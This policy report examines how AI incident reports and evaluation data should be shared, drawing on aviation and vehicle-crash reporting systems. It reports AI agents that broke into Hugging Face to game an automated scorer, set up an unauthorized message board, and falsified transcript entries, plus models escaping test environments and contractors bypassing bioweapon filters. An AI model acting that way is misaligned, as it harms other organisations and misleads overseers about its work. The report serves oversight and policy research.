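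## Who should receive incident and near-miss reports from public pilots?

Unlike test scores, which come from planned tests, incident reports exist only if the person who saw something go wrong decides to write it down, and that person may be partly to blame. Suppose an AI assistant invents an appeal deadline, and an official copies it into a letter but notices the mistake just before posting it. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Nobody else knows about it, and to report it the official would have to admit trusting the software too much.

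The terms for incident reports have to make people willing to report, preserve the details, and allow reports from different places to be combined. This is because a deadline invented by an AI system looks like an isolated error until four other offices report the same thing.

Aviation learned from a crash that near-miss reports need to reach other operators. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic instruction, descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

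### Aviation: protecting the person who reports

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA, the US space agency, has run it since April 1976. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA had recognised that its power to punish people would discourage them from trusting the system.

Suppose the pilot of a plane misreads an instruction, flies 1,000 feet too low with no other aircraft nearby, and reports it to NASA online or by post. Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. NASA cannot order a correction itself, but if the report describes a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart, the analysts can send an alert without the pilot's name to whoever can correct it.

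The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for fuller study. They may call the pilot with questions, which is possible only because the report is confidential rather than anonymous. They then return the part of the form with the pilot's name, as proof of reporting, and remove identifying details from the rest. After a final check, the coded report enters a public database and NASA destroys the original.

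The pilot also gets limited protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
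4. The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have known about it.

People use the system heavily. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. It received 90,100 in 2014 and 106,087 in 2023, and has collected over 2.3 million in total.

Researchers can learn from these reports how mistakes happen. NASA credits the reports with contributing to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which limits distractions during critical parts of a flight. Smaller corrections are easier to trace to them. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted warning that pilots could miss in bad weather. More recently, *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System* described using language models to search the reports for ways crews recovered from trouble.

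The reports cannot be used to measure how often mistakes happen, because nobody knows what share of errors people report in any year. The number of reports fell by 39% in 2020, but airlines were flying far less. Much of the material also never reaches the database. An older InvestigateWest article reported that a team of about 10 part-time experts fully processed only 20% of reports, and that the budget had not grown since 1997. Because NASA destroys the original reports, researchers cannot go back to them with new questions.

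### Vehicle crashes: naming the company

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, takes nearly the opposite approach. Since 2021 it has ordered named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

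NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires companies to report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, it also covers crashes after which a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes of these systems monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000 or if their vehicle hit something. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

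The previous version of NHTSA's reporting rules required companies to report the worst crashes within one day. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* explains that this forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. The new version also drops the requirement for duplicate reports and empty monthly reports. NHTSA estimates that the changes cut the yearly burden from 31,319 hours to 19,208. These savings seem reasonable, although the public record no longer has to include some minor bumps.

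In its order, NHTSA tells companies that it intends to publish what they submit and gives no assurance of confidentiality, citing the Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* decision. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened.

Researchers need the crash narrative more than any other part of a report, and Tesla withheld every one for most of a year. Fortune (2026) noted that the confidentiality rules allowed the company to report that its robotaxis had crashed and leave out the circumstances. NHTSA keeps such material closed until its chief counsel rules on the claim, so a company can keep it secret for months just by requesting confidentiality. Other robotaxi operators, including Waymo and Zoox, published detailed accounts, which makes it hard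 to believe that publication would have seriously harmed Tesla's business.

In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 narratives, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reprinted them. In six of the crashes, another road user hit a stationary Tesla, which is hardly a software failure. In two others, a remote operator took over a stuck car and drove it into a fence or a barricade. While the narratives were secret, the public could not see this weakness in the human backup or the evidence in Tesla's favour.

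Electrek (2026) reported a third crash under remote control, in Houston, that July. Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators step in, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three crashes came from 30 interventions or 30,000. The whole data set has the same gap, because companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that a company whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns about more of them.

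Researchers can often see the company's account without the evidence behind it. In March 2026, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asked NHTSA to keep secret the marked parts of the company's answers to questions about eight reported incidents.

California collects something closer to near misses. Its Department of Motor Vehicles publishes yearly reports of "disengagements", in which a safety driver takes over from the software because of a technical failure or another concern. The reports include mileage, so a researcher can calculate each company's disengagement rate. Test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026).

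The rate is hard to interpret because a cautious company may tell its drivers to take over early. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that companies and others also objected that the reports included routine events with no bearing on safety. Rules adopted in April 2026 replace these reports with reports of system failures. Companies must also report stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Hard braking is a good measure of near misses because a sensor can record it and nobody has to admit a mistake.

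### What the AI incident laws would catch

Three laws could require someone to report an incident in a public AI pilot. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most capable models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers mostly the same companies. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers providers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for deciding who receives public benefits.

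| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must report** | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems |
| **What they must report** | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
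| **Usual deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases |
| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The national market surveillance authority |
| **What researchers can expect to see** | An anonymised yearly summary | The office's yearly report | Whatever the authority chooses to publish |

California's definition is narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California Assembly committee analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts if it results in death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, even if no one is injured, when this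 happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. Members of the public can report too, so an official running a pilot could contact the state directly. But the public cannot obtain the reports through a records request, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. State officials may share them with the governor, legislators, the federal government and other state agencies, but researchers are not on that list.

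The law offers researchers even less than the aviation system, which publishes individual accounts. The law also gives companies less reason to be candid, because their reports may reach officials who can punish them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny.

The EU's reporting duty, set out in Article 73 of the AI Act, covers more kinds of harm. An organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as an agency running a pilot, must inform the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident. The duty also applies to companies testing high-risk systems in the real world. But the EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules until December 2027 or later, so Article 73 probably applies to few pilots at present. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

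Now suppose an AI agent in a benefits office deletes 300 case files, and the office restores them from a backup the same afternoon. Nobody is hurt, so neither American law appears to apply. In Europe, the deletion would probably not count as a serious incident, because the office corrected it before it affected anyone. The General Services Administration's AI clause requires 72-hour notice only for a breach of the clause, and the deletion may not be one. Outsiders may never hear about it, although every other office using the same agent would want to know.

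SB 53 still would not help if the agent wrongly cut off someone's payments. The law does not cover government systems that score or profile people in ways that can cause them to lose services (CalMatters, 2025).

Most other countries have no better arrangement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

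### GOLD EAGLE and a possible sharing centre

The US government has one new channel for pooling reports, the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Since its launch on 14 July 2026, it has taken reports from many industries and decided which are most urgent. Companies join voluntarily. If the agent in the benefits office had found a flaw in the database software, GOLD EAGLE would be a natural place to report it. But the deleted files resulted from a fault in the agent's behaviour. Protect Democracy has complained that outsiders cannot tell whether the clearinghouse accepts incidents of that kind, because the government has not published its terms.

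Companies' willingness to take part depends heavily on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyber threats and defences in the ways it permits. It also limits how regulators can use that information against them, much as the FAA limits penalties for aircraft pilots. When GOLD EAGLE began, a senior official said that without these protections "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

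Congress let the protections lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and later extended them to 30 September 2026. The Senate's version of the next stopgap funding law extended them to 11 December, when the stopgap now in force ends, so they are probably still in effect but due to expire within days unless Congress acts again. A company therefore cannot be sure what protection it will have if it reports a flaw next month.

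The drawback for researchers is the Act's exemption from freedom of information requests, which the government has also cited to withhold its testing framework. Secrecy may be justified while attackers could still exploit a flaw, but it is less justified a year after the flaw is fixed.

The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a second channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, hospitals and other industries already have such centres, which collect and circulate warnings from their members. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists. Among measures for AI security, the group ranked better sharing of incidents and threats second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. This is a small group's opinion, but it suggests that people in industry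 see a benefit in sharing too.

A centre of this kind would suit urgent warnings about attacks. It would work less well for public pilots if only members could read the reports, since a university studying false answers might not qualify for membership. Vendors would also be members, and an official might hesitate to criticise a supplier in front of its competitors.

### The Hugging Face investigation

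Outsiders have learned the most about an AI incident when a company let them read the transcripts. About six weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an account of the attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. None of the three took payment from OpenAI.

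They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They read about 1,300 transcripts, with the help of AI models, along with 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described models that broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, and about 700 joined the attack. This suggests that protecting the answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack, but removing the impossible tasks might have helped. A short and plain statement to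 a state office would probably leave out the detail that changed the explanation.

The choice of transcripts also mattered. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit, it added a much larger set covering agents that had used the message board. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. With only the first set, they could not have said how many agents read the board but did not join the attack.

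Even the raw records needed checking, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found only small trials of this, but could not rule out subtler cases. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

No law required OpenAI to grant this access, and the company decided how much to give. It set the dates in question, and the agreed scope left out its safeguards, its own investigation and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it cut some background on that model's training. Wijk and colleagues believe they disclosed any other removals that were important to their conclusions.

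METR had asked for more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal to let outside investigators run the models and search the training data. A LessWrong commenter, under a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while restricting it. They wanted the law to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

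One argument for compulsion is that the next company may be less willing to cooperate. In November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of missing or ignoring warning signs before the attack. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that inviting investigators in is dangerous. But immunity would be the wrong remedy for an event like this one. The aviation system does not excuse accidents or crimes, and a break-in that harmed another company is much closer to an accident than to a near miss. SB 53 might not have required a report of the attack, because nobody was injured.

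### Where a pilot's reports should go

An official who nearly sends out a deadline that an AI system made up should be able to report it to a body that does not buy, sell or regulate AI. The agency's managers should not be the only recipients, because they may have promised that the pilot would succeed. The vendor needs the technical details quickly to fix the fault, but it has little reason to warn other customers. If the error did real harm, the relevant regulator should also receive a report, as happens after a plane crash.

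NIST is probably the closest American equivalent of NASA for this purpose. It has no power to punish anyone and knows how to measure AI systems. Its main weakness is independence, since its AI center, CAISI, relies on developers' goodwill, and officials reportedly paused CAISI's public reports in June. A reporting service inside NIST would need its own staff and a legal duty to publish.

Reports should protect the identities of the people involved but name the product. The aviation database removes the pilot's identity but normally keeps the type of aircraft, which is needed to spot a faulty design. An AI report should likewise remove the identities of the official and any member of the public but keep the model, its version, the prompt and the false answer. Vendors may dislike being identifiable, but a handful of companies supply most of the assistants that governments use, and a report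 that concealed the product would be of little use to the next office that installs it.

The agency should also give the reporting body the number of sessions in the pilot. Five invented deadlines in 200 letters would be a reason to stop using the assistant, while five in 200,000 might be fewer than the staff make on their own.

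## How much secrecy is justified, and how can researchers work within it?

A public database that named products and quoted their false answers would worry vendors, and some entries might also worry security officials. The main reasons for keeping test data secret are to protect trade secrets and personal data, to withhold dangerous details, to prevent test questions from leaking, and to keep companies volunteering for tests. Each reason is sound for some records, but an official who wants to withhold others can easily stretch it to cover them.

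| Reason | Data it covers | Data it seldom covers |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade secrets** | Special model versions; parts of transcripts, logs and records of fixes | Scores; test items that the agency wrote |
| **Dangerous detail** | Special model versions; test items on weapons or hacking; transcripts, incident reports and records of fixes that describe a working attack | Most scores |
| **Leaked test questions** | Held-out test items and the transcripts that quote them | Scores; incident reports from pilots |
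| **Personal data** | Transcripts, logs and incident reports from pilots | Scores; records of scripted tests |
| **Loss of volunteers** | Potentially all seven kinds | Data that a vendor must supply under a paid contract |

### Trade secrets

Developers have secrets that a rival could use. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A company that learned a competitor's methods could therefore save a great deal of money. Some test data might reveal those methods. For example, evaluators get more precise results if they can see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word, but researchers have used such probabilities to work out part of a private model's internal structure.

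Ordinary transcripts reveal less. Nicholas (2024) warns in *Grounding AI Policy* that a competitor could use a model's answers in chat logs to build a cheaper copy. But that would normally take far more answers than a few hundred recorded failures, and any paying customer can collect answers from the public product.

Companies also tend to use the label "intellectual property" loosely. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the full and public versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR (2026) found that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR still thought that publishing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, though it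 had a reservation about part of one.

Redaction is enough to protect most trade secrets in test data, as long as someone independent reads what the company wants to cut. It doesn't work for special model versions, because a developer cannot withhold part of a model and still give researchers something useful to test.

### Dangerous detail

Special model versions are also the most dangerous thing to share, and they can leak even through people with legitimate work to do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to reach Anthropic models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, one of the models within their reach was Mythos Preview, running without the filters that block dangerous biology answers. Nobody took the model's weights, and Anthropic cut off the access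 within 90 minutes of learning about it. But it learned from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks.

This is good evidence against lending out such models freely. It is much weaker evidence against releasing written records, whose danger depends on what they describe and when they come out. An agency could usually release the transcript of an attack on a software flaw some months after the flaw is fixed, when customers have had time to install the update. Instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous, so an agency should cut them from anything it publishes and restrict access to the original, if it keeps it at all.

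Scores seldom need this protection. From CAISI's published hacking scores for Mythos Preview, a criminal would learn only that a capable model is capable.

### Leaked test questions

Test questions often end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. It also cites a later study in which scores rose with the amount of leaked material, and the effect was greater in larger models.

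Leaks of this kind can be accidental, but Bucknall and colleagues also worry about deliberate cheating. They compare it with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised the official emissions test from clues such as speed and steering wheel position. An AI developer would not need such clues, because it usually knows when an evaluator is testing its model.

Evaluators therefore have good reason to hide their questions from developers, but they usually test a private model through an API, an online connection to the developer's own computers, where the developer could read and store the questions. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep nothing, but an evaluator can't easily check. For this reason, the team behind ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private ones. An agency that sends its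 questions through an API and then refuses to show them to a university has still exposed them to the developer, the party it had more reason to hide them from.

Hidden questions can also be flawed, with a wrong answer key or an ambiguous instruction. Publishing them later deals with most of this. The agency can release a few examples at the start and the full set once it is retired. Meanwhile, it can let a few reviewers inspect the live questions under controlled access.

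### Personal data

In a pilot, an official's prompt may mention a claimant's illness or debts. Nicholas notes that people also tell chatbots things they do not expect anyone else to read, and that their identities can be hard to hide. Deleting names may not be enough if the text describes the only dentist in a small town.

These privacy concerns don't apply to most government evaluations, because testers write the prompts and invent any people in them. An agency that cites privacy to withhold a scripted hacking test should have to identify the people whose privacy is at risk.

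Researchers can use pooled counts to answer many questions about how often an assistant fails in a pilot, as long as the groups are large enough. The agency can show how it fails by publishing a few examples with sensitive details removed or replaced. Only researchers who need to search all the conversations would require controlled access.

Users could also donate their own conversations. Nicholas thinks this raises few privacy concerns but warns that people with the interest and technical skill to donate may not be typical users. Donation works less well in a benefits office, because the official who agrees to share a prompt cannot consent for the claimant whose letter it contains.

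### Loss of volunteers

Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can withdraw. This harms small programmes most. Only five organisations joined NIST's ARIA pilot, according to Amironesei and colleagues, so a single withdrawal would have removed a fifth of its participants.

Nobody has good evidence on how many AI developers would leave if an agency insisted on publication, and the face recognition companies that kept entering NIST's tests are only a rough guide. AI companies' recent promises are more relevant. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company and others have pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company that has made such a pledge can still refuse a particular test, but it would have to explain the refusal.

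An agency that fears losing participants can publish only pooled results for a time, or wait to name a model until it has been on sale for several months. It would be hard to justify withholding everything permanently for fear that companies will leave, when perhaps none has threatened to.

### What secrecy costs

The first drawback of secrecy is that outsiders have to take important findings on trust. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies with reporting this, but adds that outsiders could not discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. Companies can be honest and still get the explanation wrong, as OpenAI partly did in its first account of the attack on Hugging Face.

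Agencies also repeat each other's work. In a made-up example, 12 departments each spend 40 staff days discovering that the same assistant invents deadlines, so the government pays for 480 staff days. If the first had published its results, the others might have needed a day or two each to confirm them.

Finally, secrecy favours the companies that do see the findings. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two governments' private feedback with helping the company improve the tools that prevent misuse of its models. This is good for Anthropic's customers, but a small developer with no agreement with either government must find the same weakness in its own model alone. Public money then pays for expert advice that mainly reaches the largest firms.

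### The participation argument in numbers

An example helps show when the fear of losing volunteers should matter. Suppose ten firms are willing to take a government test, and each test produces 100 transcripts.

Under confidential terms, all ten firms join, but each lets the agency publish only 10% of its 100 transcripts, so the public gets 10 × 100 × 0.10 = 100 transcripts. Under open terms, four firms refuse, but the other six allow publication of 60%, so the public gets 6 × 100 × 0.60 = 360.

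If *n* firms accept the open terms, the two policies yield the same number of transcripts when *n* × 100 × 0.60 = 100, so *n* is about 1.7. On these numbers, even if eight of the ten firms refused, the remaining two would supply 120 transcripts, more than the 100 the public would get under the other policy.

The result isn't decisive, because the sum treats every transcript as equally useful and the firms with the worst products have the most reason to leave. Suppose that the six firms that stay have one serious failure each in their 100 transcripts, while the four that leave have ten each. Under confidential terms there are 46 serious failures, and a random tenth of the transcripts would contain 4.6 of them on average. Under open terms there are only six, and a random 60% of the transcripts would contain 3.6 on average. Open terms would therefore give the public more than three times as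 many transcripts but fewer serious failures on average.

With the same numbers of firms, confidential terms reveal more failures only if the firms that leave fail more than 7.5 times as often as those that stay. The comparison also assumes that the tenth is chosen at random. If each firm chooses which ten transcripts to release, it can pick ten in which nothing went wrong, and the public may see no serious failures. An agency that accepts a low share should therefore at least pick the sample itself.

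The sum also omits what the agency itself learns. Its staff could read 1,000 transcripts under the confidential terms but only 600 under the open ones. If one of the firms missing under the open terms makes the most capable model, the government might lose its only early warning of a serious danger. The tenth example of a familiar failure also adds less than the first, so 360 transcripts are not exactly 3.6 times as useful as 100.

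The calculation also assumes that researchers must either receive a transcript they can publish or never see it. If they could analyse all 1,000 transcripts without taking copies away, the agency would gain much less by choosing one set of terms over the other.

### How controlled access works

The simplest form of controlled access is a secure research environment, a closed system where researchers can log in and work on the data but cannot download them. Staff check any table or text before it leaves the system. Britain's Office for National Statistics runs a service like this for unpublished official data, and requires researchers to be accredited and each project to be approved.

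This would suit pilot transcripts well, but the environment needs its own AI models and enough computing power to run them. Someone searching a million agent messages will want a model to help, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. The checking can also be slow, and a researcher who finds the perfect example of a failure may be allowed to publish only a description of it.

Under a stricter arrangement, the researcher never sees the transcripts. The agency supplies dummy data in the same format, and the researcher uses them to write a program that, for example, counts how often an agent claimed success after failing a task. The agency checks the program, runs it on the real transcripts and returns the total. Nicholas suggests that companies could run queries for researchers in this way.

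Even totals can reveal secrets. If one query counts an office's conversations about debt and a second repeats the count without one official, the difference between the answers is the number of conversations that official had about debt. The agency can add a little random noise to each answer, a technique called differential privacy. But noise distorts small counts most, and counts of rare but serious failures are likely to be small. Researchers can also count only what they thought to look for, whereas transcripts are useful mainly because they can show behaviour nobody expected.

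CAISI's 2026 agreement with OpenMined, a CRADA, concerns methods of this kind for evaluations in which the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential. The two will use PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for running one organisation's code on another's private data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI's effects at work among the intended results. The announcement describes planned research and does not offer outside researchers access to CAISI's existing transcripts.

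### A test in which neither side sees the other's secrets

PySyft can also help with a harder problem, in which the developer and the evaluator each need some information that the other wants to keep private. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem.

The evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer does not want to release. The developer may need assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed tests. The easiest way to get it is to watch the questions as they arrive, but the evaluator does not want the developer to see them. Bucknall and colleagues reviewed the proposals for secure testing in 2025 and found that most protected only the developer.

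One solution uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer in which the hardware encrypts everything in memory. The owner of the computer cannot read what is inside. The chip can also produce a signed fingerprint of the software that is running, which changes if anybody alters the software. Trask and colleagues describe a test with an enclave in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and any code for scoring the answers.
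2. One of them rents a computer with an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to use.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can provide a dummy model or a dummy test for the other to practise on.
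5. Each side uploads its secrets and its code. It may black out parts of the code if the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave.
6. Each side reads the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and decides whether to approve it. Nothing runs until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

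Anthropic and UK AISI tried an early version in 2024 with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology data set, so neither risked a real secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the first such test of a private, commercially important model, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026. The test used the software named in CAISI's agreement, but CAISI was not a partner.

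AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on auditing AI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts, on harmful content in a Singaporean setting. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

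### What the evaluators still had to trust

The pilot did not fully meet its own standard. Google's engineers could not easily rebuild the model's code from open-source parts, so some of it stayed closed to inspection and outside the list of approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. In principle, the hidden code could contain an instruction to copy the questions.

Google also had several roles. An enclave protects its users from the company that owns the computer, unless that company colludes with the maker of the chip. Here the computer belonged to Google's cloud business, and the evaluators wanted to hide their questions from Google's AI business. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what software was running. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, acknowledge that this requires others to trust the company more. The next test would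 be more convincing if it used a computer Google doesn't own and an independent verification service.

Trask and colleagues, citing a publication by the chip maker Nvidia, put the extra computing at less than 5% and say that legal agreements and code review now take up most of the effort. They give no figure for the staff time. A review by the security firm NCC Group (2025) gives a rough idea of what careful checking can involve. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days examining Google's Private AI Compute, a different system for processing private data, and the review excluded one of the underlying security platforms. A small agency could not afford that for each test, though it could share the cost with others if they all used the same software.

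Another limit is that the pilot ran only a small model on a single Nvidia chip. The largest models need many linked machines, a setup Trask and colleagues have not yet tried. Tests of AI agents may be harder still, because an agent often needs to browse the web or use outside tools, and an enclave works by stopping data from getting out.

Hiding the questions from the developer also has disadvantages. If Google cannot see the prompts or answers, it cannot advise the evaluator, and it cannot fix a dangerous failure until the evaluator chooses to share it. After an audit by the organisation that became METR, Anthropic staff said they could have helped it find more problems if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but would prefer to give evaluators more information about the model and let them remain independent.

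The results of a private test can also stay secret. The technical report on the pilot explains the procedure but gives no safety scores for Gemini, so the public learned that the method worked but not how the model performed. The same technology could work for a test whose results both sides had agreed in advance to publish.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building these protections more deeply into AI hardware, using devices that would reveal only the final result of a test to each side. The devices could also prove that a developer had run certain tests at regular intervals during training. This would help spot when a dangerous ability first appeared, but developers would have to install the hardware.

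### Who chooses the researchers, and who can block publication?

Software can enforce an agreement about who sees what, but people still have to decide who may take part. In the double-blind test, either side can refuse to approve the other's code. In a secure research environment, the host could reject a project because it looks embarrassing and give a different reason.

Developers have so far chosen most of the outsiders who get deep access. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six evaluators from METR access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions and that Anthropic has no veto. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

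The two accounts are compatible, but the power to cut facts can come close to a veto if the conclusion depends on them. In earlier reviews, METR provided some protection by reading the passages Anthropic had removed from its own report and telling the public whether the cuts were reasonable. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also tries to mark where its conclusions rest on evidence that readers cannot see. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, but that is better than relying on the company's alone.

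On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised in September. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the assessors can do little about the difference except point it out.

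The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by firms they selected. This slightly overstates the problem, since CAISI and UK AISI also test models, but they too need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased one. The federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest accreditation, partly to maintain quality when the public cannot see the test.

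A government that already holds the transcripts has an easier task, because it does not need a developer to choose the researchers. It could let an independent panel approve anyone with relevant skills, a sound plan and no financial stake in the result. The developer could comment on security risks but would have no vote. The host could check a draft for personal data, secrets and dangerous instructions within a fixed time, but could not change the conclusions. The panel might make poor decisions, and established universities would probably get approval more easily than independent researchers, but rejected applicants could at least learn the reason.

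### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

Most researchers will never get inside a company or a secure government system. They can test the public product, but doing so may break its terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Some companies' terms prohibited jailbreaking even for research on national security threats. Researchers who broke the terms risked losing their accounts or being sued. Companies may have changed their terms since the brief appeared in February 2025.

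NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, lists legal claims that researchers could face, including breach of copyright, breach of contract and evading the controls that protect a system. It also covers the risks that access poses to companies' secrets and safeguards, and to the privacy of people whose data an evaluation might reveal.

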